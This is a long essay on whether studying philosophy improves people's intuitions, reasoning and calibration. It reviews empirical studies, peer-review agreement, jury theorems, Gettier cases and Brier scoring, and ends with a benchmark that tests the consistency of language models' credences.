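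Daily Nous' *Does Studying Philosophy Develop Special Skills That Improve One's Intuitions?* describes a study in which Maćkiewicz, Kuś and Hensel followed philosophy undergraduates and a comparison group for three and a half years and asked them for verdicts on several well-known thought experiments. They conclude that the results do not fit well with the assumption that formal training develops skills that make judgments about cases more credible. Because the study followed undergraduates rather than professionals, it could have missed a skill that takes decades to develop.

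Philosophers show their clearest advantage on questions about knowledge. In an earlier experiment by Horvath and Wiegmann, about 34% of lay people agreed that a little girl in one story knew the outcome of a coin flip, compared with 4% of epistemologists. The epistemologists were presumably right. But the researchers also used cases modelled on a driver who sees a real barn in an area full of convincing fakes. Most epistemologists are supposed to agree that the driver does not know it is a barn, yet those in the experiment tended to say that people in such cases do have knowledge. Either they or the accepted view must be wrong, and the experiment could not show which.

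## Whether studying philosophy improves reasoning

Unlike verdicts on the fake-barn thought experiment, tests of logic and reading have answer keys, so researchers can measure whether people who study philosophy get better at them. In the United States, philosophy graduates have scored very well since at least the 1980s on the GRE, a graduate school entrance exam, and on the LSAT, a law school entrance exam that consists mainly of logic questions. Philosophy departments often advertise these results.

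The results would look the same if studying philosophy didn't improve reasoning but attracted people who already reasoned well. Suppose philosophy students average 65 on a college entrance test and 70 on a reasoning test at the end of college, while other students average 55 and 60. Suppose also that, among students of the same subject, each extra point on the entrance test goes with 0.7 of a point on the final one. The philosophy students' 10-point head start then predicts a final lead of 7 points, so philosophy might have added only 3 of the 10 points by which they actually lead. If their head start had been 15 points, the predicted lead would be 10.5, more than the actual 10, and studying philosophy would look slightly harmful.

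This adjustment accounts only for the abilities that the entrance test measures. If the test contains no logic questions, and the philosophy students were already better at logic than their entrance scores suggest, their courses account for less than the remaining 3 points.

Prinzing and Vazquez (2024) reviewed the evidence in *Does Studying Philosophy Make People Better Thinkers?* and concluded that published test averages could not show whether philosophy improves reasoning or attracts people who already reason well. For example, college entrance test companies group prospective philosophy students with those planning to study theology and religious studies, and many people choose philosophy only after taking a first course in college. To adjust for earlier ability, researchers need scores from the same students at the start and end of college.

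### Half a million American students

In *Studying Philosophy Does Make People Better Thinkers*, Prinzing and Vazquez (2025) analysed surveys of 649,511 students at 804 American colleges, including 4,843 philosophy majors. The students had reported their scores on the SAT, a college entrance test, when they arrived. Those who graduated between 1994 and 2004 also reported any GRE or LSAT scores. More recent students rated their own intellectual habits in their first and final years.

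Philosophy did attract stronger students, as measured by the verbal part of the SAT. A verbal score one standard deviation higher went with 57% higher odds of majoring in philosophy, though scores on the mathematics part made no significant difference. The table shows the differences that remained after adjusting for SAT scores or, for the two self-rating scales, for first-year answers.

| Measure | Philosophy majors compared with others, after adjustment | Rank among majors |
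|---|---|---|
| GRE Verbal | 573 against 540 | 1st of 57 |
| LSAT | 157 against 155 | 1st of 57 |
| GRE Quantitative | no significant difference | 30th of 57 |
| Habits of Mind (self-rated) | 0.24 standard deviations higher | 1st of 62 |
| Pluralistic Orientation (self-rated) | 0.21 standard deviations higher | 6th of 62 |

Philosophy majors' results in mathematics were ordinary. If the adjustment had failed to remove a general advantage in ability, they would probably have come out ahead there too. A second analysis, which also adjusted for factors such as family income, parents' education and political views, gave nearly the same figures.

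Perhaps only the best philosophy majors take the GRE or LSAT, while weaker students in other subjects take them too. Prinzing and Vazquez reasoned that SAT scores would then predict test-taking more strongly among philosophy majors than among other students, and found no sign of this. But philosophy majors were about three and a half times as likely as other students to take the LSAT. Some may have chosen philosophy because they already planned to go to law school, and people who expect for years to take a logic test may prepare for it more thoroughly.

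The main weakness, as in the example, is that adjusting for SAT scores may not fully account for students' earlier logical ability, since the SAT has no logic section, as Prinzing and Vazquez acknowledge. Students also decide whether to continue with philosophy partly based on how good they are at it, which they find out after taking the SAT. The study makes it likely that philosophy courses improve verbal and logical reasoning somewhat, but the benefit could well be smaller than 33 points on the GRE or 2 on the LSAT.

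The self-ratings are harder to interpret. On the Habits of Mind scale, students report how often in the past year they did things like asking questions in class or supporting an opinion with a logical argument. Philosophy teachers require students to do both, so a higher score may reflect the coursework more than the student's character. On the Pluralistic Orientation scale, students rate themselves on qualities such as openness to having their views challenged. Comparing their answers with those from their first year corrects for a constant tendency to flatter themselves, but not for one that grew while they studied a subject in which open-mindedness is prized. Vazquez and Prinzing (2025) add in *Studying philosophy does make people better thinkers*, an article for general readers, that their measures cannot show whether graduates use their abilities to pursue truth or personal gain.

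### Resisting the tempting answer

The bat-and-ball puzzle comes from the Cognitive Reflection Test, a set of three questions, each with a tempting wrong answer. Livengood and colleagues used the test in the 2010 study that found philosophers more reflective than equally educated people. But the test has since become famous, and scores also depend on mathematical ability. In the first of two studies in Byrd's *Great Minds Do Not Think Alike* (2022), 28% of participants had seen the questions before and 13% knew the answers.

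For the second study, with 705 people, Byrd added 14 less familiar questions, most of them not mathematical. In one, people had to judge whether "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals" together imply that roses are flowers. They don't, although the conclusion is true. People with graduate training in philosophy again did better. Among them, those who had studied philosophy for longer gave more correct answers, but the number of courses they had taught made no difference. This could be because studying philosophy makes people more reflective, or because less reflective people tend to leave philosophy.

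Some evidence supports the second explanation. Prinzing and Vazquez's 2024 review includes a survey of 157 students in the first week of an introductory philosophy course, most of whom had probably never studied the subject. These students already gave more correct answers on a similar test than American adults, including those with graduate degrees. Prinzing and Vazquez suspect that selection explains most or all of philosophers' advantage in reflection.

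They also reanalysed Byrd's data and found no difference between people with doctorates in philosophy and people with doctorates or professional degrees in other fields, such as physicians and lawyers. This seems to conflict with the 2010 result. However, both groups scored close to the maximum, so the questions may have been too easy to reveal a difference. Byrd also recruited many participants through philosophy blogs, so the physicians and lawyers in the sample may not be typical of their professions.

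A low score also may not reflect poor thinking. Levy (2022) argues in *What does the CRT measure?* that people may do badly on the test because of rational processes.

### Mapping arguments

The evidence that philosophy courses in general improve reasoning is weaker than the graduates' scores might suggest. The 2024 review describes an analysis of 52 studies, which found that students in philosophy courses did not improve more in critical thinking than students in other courses. But students who learned a technique called argument mapping improved substantially more.

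Argument mapping means drawing the structure of an argument (van Gelder, 2015, *Using argument mapping to improve critical thinking skills*). The conclusion usually goes at the top, with the reasons for it on branches below and objections marked in a different colour. Two claims share a branch if neither supports the conclusion without the other, and go on separate branches if each supports it alone. The student must also add any premise the author left unstated.

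Cullen, Fan and colleagues (2018), in *Improving analytical reasoning and argument understanding*, tested a 12-week Princeton seminar that taught argument mapping using real philosophical texts, such as Judith Thomson's "A Defense of Abortion". Between 2013 and 2017, 105 first-year students took it, in classes of 15. They spent about five and a half hours a week on problem sets, and received comments on both their draft maps and their revised ones. The comparison group was 56 other first-year students, most of whom had wanted a place in the seminar but had not got one.

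Both groups took a set of LSAT logic questions at the start of the semester and another at the end. The seminar students answered 2.6 more questions correctly the second time, and the others 0.48 more. Cullen and colleagues compare the seminar students' improvement to the difference between the median scores at a top-10 American law school and a top-30 one. But the seminar students started slightly lower, with 15.9 correct answers compared with 17.4, and people with low first scores tend to improve more. Adjusting for first scores reduced the seminar's advantage from about 2.1 questions to 1.5, which is still a considerable gain from one course.

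A grader who did not know which students had taken the seminar also compared 15 essays by seminar students with 44 from a large introductory philosophy course. The seminar students' essays showed a better understanding of the arguments and earned higher grades. Both groups had been taught philosophy, so the difference suggests that how philosophy is taught matters.

The maps may not account for all of the improvement. The seminar students had small classes and intensive teaching, and the comparison group did not get equally intensive practice in analysing arguments without maps. Working in groups may also have helped. In another study, Dwyer, Hogan and Stewart found that students who began a mapping course with poor critical thinking skills seemed to benefit, while those who began with strong skills got worse. Journals are also less likely to publish studies that find no effect, so the published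 results may overstate the benefit.

In *Mapping an Argument*, Cullen told Princeton Alumni Weekly that engaging with arguments is like learning the guitar, because people improve at both with practice and the right feedback. His seminar is a good example of the practice Andow found missing for case judgments. But students got feedback on whether they had represented Thomson's argument about abortion correctly, and they could become excellent at representing arguments without learning whether abortion is permissible.

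The seminar also shows how the effects of training and selection can be confused. Four times as many of its students intended to major in philosophy at the end as at the start. In a later comparison of majors, these students would appear unusually good at logic, partly because of a course they took before choosing philosophy.

### Philosophy in English primary schools

Adults choose whether to study philosophy, but researchers can randomly assign schools to teach it. In Philosophy for Children, a programme that began in the United States in 1970, pupils discuss a concept such as truth, fairness or bullying after a story or film introduces it. *Philosophy for Children* (Gorard, Siddiqui and See, 2015) reports a randomised trial of the programme in 48 English schools. After just under a year of about one session a week, pupils were ahead of the comparison group by 0.12 standard deviations in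 reading and 0.10 in mathematics, or roughly two months' progress, but showed almost no gain in writing. On a separate test of cognitive ability, they gained slightly, and only on the verbal part.

Critics complained that the evaluators had not tested whether chance could explain the results. The Education Endowment Foundation, which paid for the trial, replied in Schools Week's *EEF defends philosophy report* that it had rated the findings as only moderately secure. It then paid for a larger trial with 198 schools. *Evaluation of philosophy for children* (Lord, Dirie and colleagues, 2021) found that this time the pupils made no additional progress in reading or mathematics. The foundation gave the result its highest security rating.

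One possible explanation is that many schools did not teach the programme properly. According to the Education Endowment Foundation's *Philosophy for Children effectiveness trial*, 35 of the 75 schools assigned to the programme were not delivering it at the expected level after two years, including six that were not delivering it at all. The trial therefore does not show whether a well-run programme would raise scores, but it is better evidence than the first trial of what happens when ordinary schools adopt one.

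The teachers' reports were much more positive than the test results. Of the teachers who used the programme, 96% felt their pupils had become more respectful of other people's opinions, and 93% felt their pupils could express their own views more clearly. The pupils' answers to a survey showed no such improvement. The survey had only two questions on these skills, so it could easily have missed a real change, but teachers who have put effort into a programme may also see progress that isn't there.

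Neither trial provides much evidence about whether children became better at philosophy. Reading and mathematics tests don't require pupils to find a hidden premise or answer an objection, so a pupil could improve at both skills without scoring higher. Some earlier studies used a reasoning test closer to the programme, but Gorard and colleagues note that its developers had designed it around the programme's curriculum, which probably favoured the children who had taken the programme.

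### From better logic to better answers

Prinzing and Vazquez suggest that skill in logic should lead people to form more true beliefs and fewer false ones. This is plausible when a mistake comes from bad inference or from misunderstanding the question, as when students confuse determinism with fatalism. On contested questions, better logic often shows people only that their beliefs conflict.

Suppose a student believes that nobody could ever have acted otherwise, that people who could not have acted otherwise deserve no blame, and that some people do deserve blame. These beliefs cannot all be true. Suppose that exactly one is false. A student who never notices the conflict keeps two true beliefs. A student with better logic notices it, rejects one belief and accepts its opposite. If the rejected belief was false, the student now has three true beliefs, but if it was true, only one. Choosing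 at random leaves an average of about 1.7 true beliefs, fewer than the original two. On average, noticing the conflict increases the number of true beliefs only if the student has a better than even chance of rejecting the false one. Suspending judgment would avoid some of the risk but leave the question unanswered.

Reflection might improve that choice. Byrd asked participants 19 philosophical questions and focused on the eight whose answers were most clearly related to reflection. After he allowed for education, personality, numeracy and other factors, reflection scores still predicted answers to only three of the eight. For example, people who gave more of the tempting wrong answers on the reflection test were more likely to believe in God. An atheist may take this as evidence that reflection leads to the truth, but a theist can reply that reflective people have some other trait that makes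 them doubt. On a question about whether names like "Santa Claus" refer to things that exist, giving more tempting answers and giving more correct answers both predicted the same view, so it is hard to say what reflection contributed.

Philosophy courses seem to change students' opinions. In a study by Kerem Oktar and colleagues, which the 2024 review describes, 137 students in an introductory ethics course and 62 psychology students gave their views on 12 controversial moral questions at the start and end of a semester. The ethics students changed their views more. They also came to rely less on intuition and emotion, and those whose reliance fell most tended to change their views most. But the researchers had no answer key for questions such as whether it is permissible to eat meat, so they could not tell whether the new opinions were better.

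Professional philosophers have had far more of this training, yet the order in which they read two trolley cases still affects their verdicts. They might have judged even worse without the training, so this does not show that it was useless. Better evidence would have to come from questions that require people to weigh conflicting considerations but have answers the researcher knows. For instance, a researcher could give students the arguments and evidence available before a scientific dispute was settled, with the names disguised, and see whether a course that raised their logic scores also helped them choose the side that turned out to be right.

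## Peer review, agreement and surviving objections as substitutes for outcomes

Few philosophical disputes have ended clearly enough for anyone to test philosophers' judgment against the outcome. But philosophers constantly hear what their colleagues think of their work, and perhaps they can learn from that instead. Kahneman and Klein accept peer judgment as a way to identify experts if the peers agree and there is evidence that their agreement reflects objective success, even if nobody has measured that success. Firefighters can meet both conditions when they say that a fire would not have spread as far under a certain captain, because they have seen how far fires spread under different captains. Philosophers may agree just as readily that a certain colleague would have handled an argument better, but they have no such outcomes to compare.

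### How far referees agree

If referees can recognize good philosophy, two referees who read the same paper should usually reach the same verdict, but it is hard to find out whether they do. Lee and Schunn (2011), in *Social Biases and Solutions for Procedural Objectivity*, observed that the vast literature on peer review had left out philosophy. They surveyed editors of general philosophy journals and received 17 replies. About 63% of the editors sometimes decided from a single review, and in those cases there is no second verdict to compare.

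Even with two reviews, raw agreement can mislead, because referees who reject most papers will often agree by chance. The Unjournal's *Unjournal data update* gives the basic correction, (*p*ₐ − *p*ₑ)/(1 − *p*ₑ), where *p*ₐ is how often two referees agree and *p*ₑ is how often they would agree if they chose independently. If each referee rejects 80% of papers, they will both reject 64% and both accept 4% by chance, so they will agree on 68%. If they actually agree on 76%, the corrected figure is 0.08/0.32, or 0.25, which means their agreement is a quarter of the way from chance to perfect.

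Agreement between referees in other fields is mostly low. Referees at one top medical journal agreed about manuscripts barely more often than chance would predict. Berk, Harvey and Hirshleifer cite a correlation of only 0.28 between referees' recommendations at a major finance conference. *Can journal reviewers dependably assess rigour, significance, and originality* found agreement of about 0.4 on significance and rigour, where 1 would be perfect, in near-ideal conditions. However, 86% of the scores were the same or one point apart on a six-point scale, so the reviewers were closer than the 0.4 figure suggests.

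In *Is Peer Review a Good Idea?*, Heesen and Bright (2021) use results like these to argue that journals should stop reviewing papers before publication. Authors would post their work online, and journals would later select from it. Heesen and Bright reason that if referees could recognize merit, even imperfectly, their verdicts would correlate more than they do.

Disagreement limits how accurate referees can be. If two referees give opposite verdicts on 40% of papers, and each paper either deserves publication or does not, one of them is wrong about each of those papers, so their average accuracy is at most 80%. But agreement does not guarantee any accuracy, because two referees who always agree could be wrong about every paper.

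Referees may also disagree because one cares more about originality and another about rigour, though both apply their standards correctly. Heesen and Bright reply that readers with different standards would then learn very little from a few referees' approval. Erosheva, Martinková and Lee (2021), in *When zero may not be zero*, urge caution about a study that found no agreement among reviewers of grant proposals, because all the proposals were of top quality. People who easily tell good work from bad may still disagree about which of several good proposals is best. Wray (2025), in *Is the Lack of Inter-referee Reliability a Threat to the Effectiveness of Peer Review?*, thinks critics overemphasise agreement between referees. *Peer review may not be such a bad idea* adds that Heesen and Bright overlook the cost of changing the system and some ways review before publication prevents bias.

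Philosophers may have an extra reason to disagree when they referee papers, because their own positions affect which objections they find obvious. In a discussion of Daily Nous' *The Questions a Referee Should Ask of the Paper They're Reviewing* (2023), a commenter quotes the philosopher Richard Chappell's complaint that referees "systematically overweight (often idiosyncratic) judgments about whether the argument is successful". A physicalist refereeing a dualist's paper may think it ignores obvious objections that another dualist would not find obvious. If this is common, authors learn as much from a rejection about the referee's philosophical position as about their paper.

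### What more judges would add

In *Jury Theorems for Peer Review*, Arvan, Bright and Heesen (2025) propose making up for unreliable referees by using more of them. Anyone could review a paper posted online, and readers would see the average score. Their argument rests on a theorem the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785. It applies when a group votes on a question with a correct answer and its members judge independently and are right more than half the time on average. Under those conditions, the larger the group, the more likely the majority is to be right.

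A small individual advantage can become a very large collective one. If each juror has a 51% chance of being right, a jury of 100 will reach the wrong verdict about 38% of the time and tie about 8% of the time. A jury of 100,000 will be wrong about once in ten billion trials, because about 49,000 jurors are expected to be wrong and a wrong verdict requires more than 50,000.

The gain depends heavily on philosophers judging independently, which they may not do because they share teachers, reading and fashions. In the table, each philosopher has a 60% chance of being right, and only the correlation between their errors varies.

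| How the philosophers reach their views | Chance that a majority of 105 is right | Chance that a majority of 1,005 is right |
|---|---|---|
| Each judges independently | 98% | almost 100% |
| Equal numbers copy each of five teachers, who judge independently | 68% | 68% |
| On one question in five, a shared bias reduces everyone's accuracy to 40%; otherwise it is 65% | 80% | 80% |

With five teachers, there are effectively only five votes, however many students are added. If the voters share a bias, a larger group makes the majority more reliably right on 80% of questions and more reliably wrong on the other 20%. Nobody could easily tell from the votes which kind of question it was, since the majority would be about 65% on the first kind and 60% on the second.

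*Jury Theorems* (Dietrich and Spiekermann 2016) argues that the theorem's two assumptions, competence and independence, are in fundamental tension. With the shared bias, for example, the philosophers are competent across all questions, but their errors are linked. If we consider only the questions where the bias operates, their remaining errors are independent, but they are wrong more often than right.

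A little copying does less damage. David Estlund showed in 1994 that a group can have opinion leaders and still benefit from its size. If 10% of philosophers copy a leader who happens to be wrong, and the rest are right 60% of the time, then 54% of all philosophers will be right. If 20% copy the leader, only 48% will be right, so the majority of a large profession will almost certainly be wrong.

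Reviewers who could read one another's reviews would probably influence one another. Levy, in *Philosophy, Bullshit, and Peer Review*, points out that readers reasonably consider who wrote a paper, where it appeared and what others have said about it. Arvan and colleagues reply that academics like to contest each other's opinions. They also cite studies in which researchers predicted whether published experiments would replicate, and those who could see others' opinions through the prices in a betting market did at least as well as those answering a survey alone. These results are encouraging, but traders who followed a mistaken crowd lost their bets when the experiments were repeated, whereas philosophers who follow one may never find out that it was mistaken.

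A further problem with using the theorem as a substitute for outcomes is that Arvan and colleagues define a paper's quality by standards that the research community broadly shares. Averaging many scores reduces the effect of individual referees' quirks. If a single referee's scores typically miss the community's average by one point, the mean of 25 independent scores will typically miss it by only 0.2. A philosopher would then know quite precisely what the profession thinks of a paper, but the profession's standards might still favour false theories.

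Muller (2025), in *Crowd-sourced peer review*, gives a model in which the chance of publishing a revolutionary idea falls towards zero as the jury of reviewers grows, if established researchers favour work consistent with their own. Philosophers have some reason to take this seriously. Katzav and Vaesen (2017), in *Pluralism and Peer Review in Philosophy*, examine how editorial policy at the journal *Mind* changed under G. E. Moore and Gilbert Ryle, and argue that reviewing has been partisan about philosophical approach. An editor's preference can affect a whole field because younger philosophers learn what good work looks like from the papers that editors accept.

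### How much philosophers agree

Philosophers could also look for agreement on the questions themselves. The largest source of evidence is David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 PhilPapers survey of professional philosophers. *Philosophical Agreement and Philosophical Progress* (Smith 2024) reports that about 79% of the respondents with an opinion accepted or leaned towards the view that there is a world outside the mind and we can know about it. The figure was 72% for a priori knowledge, which does not depend on experience, and 62% for the analytic–synthetic distinction, between sentences that are true by meaning alone ("all bachelors are unmarried") and sentences whose truth also depends on the world.

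These are majorities, but a chemist would be alarmed if 38% of chemists did not accept a basic distinction in chemistry. Chalmers argued in 2015 that philosophy has progressed less than the hard sciences because philosophers have converged less on answers to their big questions. He meant convergence on the truth, since agreeing on a mistake would not be progress. He also thought philosophers lack premises that nearly everyone accepts, so someone who dislikes a conclusion can usually find a premise to deny.

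If Condorcet's assumptions held, even a 62% majority would be overwhelming evidence. Of the 1,703 philosophers with an opinion on the analytic–synthetic distinction, about 1,056 favoured it. Even if all the others opposed it and each philosopher had just a 51% chance of being right, the 409 extra votes would favour the distinction by (0.51/0.49)⁴⁰⁹, or more than ten million to one. Nobody thinks the survey is evidence that strong, so the assumptions must be badly wrong.

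One likely reason is that philosophers share teachers. G. A. Cohen noticed that he and most of his contemporaries at Oxford accepted the analytic–synthetic distinction, while most philosophers of their generation who had studied at Harvard rejected it. W. V. Quine, the distinction's best-known critic, taught at Harvard. The two groups were presumably about equally clever and had access to the same books. If Harvard had trained more of the world's philosophers, the majority might well have rejected the distinction.

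Smith thinks philosophers may be independent enough for the theorem, since they rarely adopt a view just because someone else holds it. Her main doubt is about their competence. In 1979, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper gave people two invented studies, one suggesting that the death penalty deters murder and one suggesting that it does not. Both supporters and opponents found the study that agreed with them more convincing. Later research found that intelligent people have this bias about as much as others do. If philosophers have it too, the majority view on a question may mostly reflect what they believed before they studied it.

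Smith concedes that this matters less for abstract questions, on which few people begin with strong convictions. She also discusses philosophers who changed their minds, such as Frank Jackson, who gave up his own argument against physicalism. Such changes are rare, but a majority made up largely of people who used to hold the opposite view would be better evidence than one whose members had never changed their minds, although converts can also follow fashion.

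### Who stays in philosophy

Agreement can also grow without anyone changing their mind or learning anything. Suppose 1,000 students read a thought experiment, and 600 say the person in it lacks knowledge while 400 say the person has it. If 30% of the first group and 10% of the second continue in philosophy, the profession gains 180 people from the first group and 40 from the second. The majority view was held by 60% of the students, but it is held by 82% of those who enter the profession.

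Wesley Buckwalter and Stephen Stich suggested that selection of this kind might help explain why women are under-represented in philosophy. They collected experiments in which men and women gave different verdicts. In one, by Christina Starmans and Ori Friedman, Peter leaves his watch on a table and takes a shower, and a burglar replaces the watch with a cheap plastic one. 71% of women but 41% of men thought Peter still knew there was a watch on the table. Philosophy teachers, most of them men, would tend to treat the men's answer as correct. A woman who gave the other answer might conclude that she was bad at the subject and leave.

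Other researchers could not confirm most of these differences between men's and women's verdicts. Toni Adleberg, Morgan Thompson and Eddy Nahmias found few when they gave both groups a range of thought experiments. Hamid Seyedsayamdost, who had been unable to reproduce the reported differences between cultures, could not reproduce most of those between men and women either. Differing verdicts therefore probably don't explain much of the shortage of women in philosophy. Philosophy courses may still select for students who agree with their teachers, because any student who finds the teacher's verdicts baffling has a reason to choose another subject. To measure this effect, researchers would need to record students' verdicts before their first philosophy course and see who continued.

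Selection probably isn't the main reason that philosophers agree about the best-known cases about knowledge. Edouard Machery and colleagues gave such cases to people in Brazil, India, Japan and the United States, and most people in all four countries tended to say, as philosophers do, that the person in the case lacked knowledge.

### What happened to the analysis of knowledge

Those cases descend from Edmund Gettier's 1963 paper, which led most philosophers to abandon the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief. In Gettier's first case, a company president tells a job applicant that another man, Jones, will get the job. The applicant has also counted ten coins in Jones's pocket, so he concludes that the man who will get the job has ten coins in his pocket. In fact the applicant will get the job, and he also happens to have ten coins in his pocket. His belief is true and he has good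 reason for it, but it doesn't seem to be knowledge.

The argument also needs two assumptions, which Gettier stated. A person can be justified in believing something false, as the applicant was about Jones. Someone who validly deduces a conclusion from a justified belief is also justified in believing the conclusion. Given these assumptions, anyone can check that the applicant meets the analysis's conditions for knowledge, so the only part of the argument without an independent check is the verdict that he does not know.

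Survival was a poor guide to whether the analysis of knowledge as justified true belief was correct. In 1948, Bertrand Russell published the example of the stopped clock to show that a true belief may not be knowledge. The example refutes the analysis as well as Gettier's cases do, yet for fifteen years hardly anyone used it that way. Surviving objections counts in a theory's favor only to the extent that people would have found a flaw if there was one, and here they overlooked a counterexample in a book by one of the most famous philosophers then alive.

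After 1963, philosophers examined accounts of knowledge much more closely. Michael Clark proposed almost at once that knowledge must not rest on anything false, which excludes the applicant because he relied on a falsehood about Jones. In 1967 Alvin Goldman proposed that the fact must cause the belief in an appropriate way. The coins in the applicant's pocket played no part in causing his belief, so this account excludes him too. Goldman later used the driver among fake barns as a counterexample to his own theory. The real barn causes the driver's belief, but he would have believed the same thing in front of a fake.

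On the usual account, Goldman's theory failed because the driver does not know, but the epistemologists in Horvath and Wiegmann's experiment tended to think that he does. So philosophers may have rejected a theory partly because of a verdict that many of them do not share. The rejection of the theory that knowledge is justified true belief is much better supported, since philosophers and most other people seem to agree about Gettier's own cases. But Brian Weatherson argued in 2003 that a sufficiently simple and systematic theory could be right even if it conflicts with common verdicts, and that the justified true belief theory might be an example.

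### Whether refutations accumulate

A defender of philosophy can point out that philosophers have learned a great deal about what knowledge is not, even if they never agree on what it is. Arvan and colleagues describe something similar in political philosophy, where critics of John Rawls's *A Theory of Justice* first disagreed about its merits and then generally agreed that it was important but flawed in particular ways. Smith also thinks that philosophers can make progress without agreeing on answers, for example by clarifying concepts and finding out which answers are possible.

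Some refutations need no verdict about a case. In 1902 Russell wrote to Gottlob Frege that a contradiction followed from the principles on which Frege was trying to base arithmetic. Frege saw at once that Russell was right, although this damaged the main work of his life. Such objections are about as good as feedback gets in philosophy, since the person with the most to lose can check them. A counterexample like Gettier's shows only that the analysis, the two assumptions and the verdict cannot all be true, but that weaker result is still secure. Philosophers have accumulated many such results and rarely need to withdraw them.

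How much refuting theories helps someone find the right one depends on which theories remain. If exactly one of ten rival theories is true and critics correctly eliminate six, someone who picks a survivor at random has a 25% chance of being right, up from 10%. But three of the four survivors are false, so survival alone is still weak evidence for any of them. If the true theory was never among the ten, all the survivors are false, and refuting more of them will not identify the true one.

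Refutations are more useful when they eliminate a whole class of theories. Linda Zagzebski argued in 1994 that philosophers can construct a Gettier case against any theory that defines knowledge as true belief plus a condition, such as justification, that a false belief could also meet. They start with a belief that meets the condition but is false through bad luck, then change the story so that unrelated good luck makes it true. This method works even against theories that nobody has proposed yet. But someone who thinks that a lucky true belief can be knowledge will reject every counterexample it produces.

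## Measuring calibration on questions that never resolve

A philosopher who cannot prove that lucky true beliefs fall short of knowledge can still assign that claim a sensible credence (a degree of belief expressed as a probability). If a philosopher's credences were as well calibrated as a weather forecaster's, other people could tell how much weight to put on each one, even if the philosopher knew very little. But checking calibration normally requires knowing which claims are true.

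### The Brier score and the missing outcome

In 1950 the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed scoring a forecast as (*q* − *o*)², where *q* is the forecaster's probability and *o* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Lower scores are better.

Suppose it rains on seven days out of ten. A forecaster who gives a 70% chance every day scores 0.09 on each wet day and 0.49 on each dry one, an average of 0.21. A forecaster who gives 90% every day scores 0.01 on each wet day and 0.81 on each dry one, an average of 0.25. The second forecaster's scores were lower, and so better, on the seven wet days, but the three dry days raised the average above the first forecaster's.

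If the real chance of rain is *p*, a forecaster who says *q* has an expected Brier score of (*q* − *p*)² + *p*(1 − *p*). The second term comes from the uncertainty of the weather, and the forecaster can't change it. The first term is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so forecasters do best by reporting what they really believe. Statisticians call a rule with this property strictly proper. *Talent Spotting in Crowd Prediction* (2023) notes that researchers usually measure forecasters' accuracy with proper rules such as Brier's.

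A philosopher with a credence of 0.8 that the mind is wholly physical scores 0.04 if that is true and 0.64 if it is false, and nobody will find out which. Since *o* is either 0 or 1, the formula multiplies out to *q*² + *o*(1 − 2*q*). We can calculate the first term from the philosopher's credence, but the second depends on the unknown outcome. Asking about more unresolved questions doesn't help, because each adds another unknown. The only credence that avoids the problem is 0.5, which scores 0.25 whatever the truth is. A philosopher could give 0.5 to everything and have a predictable score, but those credences wouldn't indicate which views are more likely to be true.

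### What disagreement reveals

Even when nobody knows the right answer to a question, the way people divide over it limits how many of them can be right. Suppose 100 philosophers choose between two incompatible answers, 55 choose one and 45 the other, and their average confidence in their choices is 0.8. If the group were well calibrated, about 80 of them would be right. But at most 55 can be, so their average confidence is at least 25 percentage points too high, and 35 points too high if the smaller group is right.

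More generally, the share of people who are right cannot exceed the share who hold the most popular answer. The group's overconfidence on the question is therefore at least its average confidence minus the share who hold that answer.

On a single question, though, this doesn't show that anyone reasoned badly. A thousand people might hear a reliable forecast of an 80% chance of rain, all be 80% confident of rain, and then see a dry day. Their confidence was 80 points too high that day, yet they were right to trust the forecast. Philosophers who have all read the same misleading argument could be in a similar position. Across many unrelated questions, such bad luck should roughly cancel out, so it is better to compare average confidence with the average size of the largest camp.

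The questions also need to be a fair sample. Suppose philosophers answer ten questions with an average confidence of 0.8. On eight of them, 90% of philosophers agree, and on the other two they split 55 to 45. The largest camp's average share is then 83%, which is compatible with good calibration. But a survey that included only the two divisive questions would make the same philosophers look 25 points overconfident. Survey designers tend to prefer divisive questions because the results are more interesting.

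The bound also doesn't show which philosophers are overconfident, and it doesn't reveal mistakes that everyone shares. It can mislead if the two camps mean different things by a term such as "free will", because then both might be right.

To apply this test to real philosophers, researchers would need their credences. The PhilPapers survey mostly recorded whether philosophers accepted a view or leaned towards it, which is not a probability. Someone could convert the answers to probabilities, but the result would depend heavily on the conversion. For example, if 62% of respondents favour a view and the rest reject it, at most 62% can be right. If half of all respondents accept their answer and half lean towards it, counting "accept" as 0.9 and "lean" as 0.65 gives an average confidence of about 0.78, which is at least 15 points too high. Counting them as 0.75 and 0.55 gives 0.65, only 3 points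 above the limit.

It is unclear whether anyone has asked a large sample of philosophers for numerical credences. Individual writers sometimes publish theirs, as Bentham's Bulldog did on whether AI could answer important moral questions. But writers who volunteer numbers may well be unusually careful about them.

### Whether credences fit together

A second kind of test needs only one person's credences. Suppose someone gives a credence of 0.3 to the claim that the mind is wholly physical, and 0.4 to the claim that the mind is wholly physical and nobody has free will. They have made a mistake, because a conjunction cannot be more probable than either of the claims it joins.

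The Brier score shows why this is a mistake, even though nobody knows whether *A* or *B* is true. The table compares these credences with a coherent pair that gives 0.35 to each.

| What is actually true | Total score for 0.3 and 0.4 | Total score for 0.35 and 0.35 |
|---|---|---|
| *A* and *B* are both true | 0.850 | 0.845 |
| *A* is true and *B* is false | 0.650 | 0.545 |
| *A* is false | 0.250 | 0.245 |

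The coherent pair does better in every case. The mathematician Bruno de Finetti proved that for any set of credences that breaks the laws of probability, there is another set that obeys them and gets a better Brier score however things turn out.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that applies this idea to language models. The benchmark, ACCoRD (Assessment of Consistency in Conceptual Reasoning Domains), covers conceptual questions, which have no accessible answer key but on which arguments can still make progress. One instance of a model might give a probability for *A* and another instance a probability for "*A* and *B*", and the benchmark checks that the second is no higher than the first. In other items, the model ranks options by preference, and the benchmark checks whether its rankings are consistent.

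Language models wrote nearly 14,000 of these constraints, which fall into 18 types and passed automated checks. Cooper and colleagues checked and approved 567 by hand, and they use only those in their overall index of conceptual reasoning. On this index, 0 corresponds to random guessing and 100 to perfect consistency. In August 2026 the highest-scoring models were still well below 100, and the researchers were very uncertain about when models would reach it. They argue that if a model is inconsistent on a set of questions, people should not, by default, trust its reasoning on those questions.

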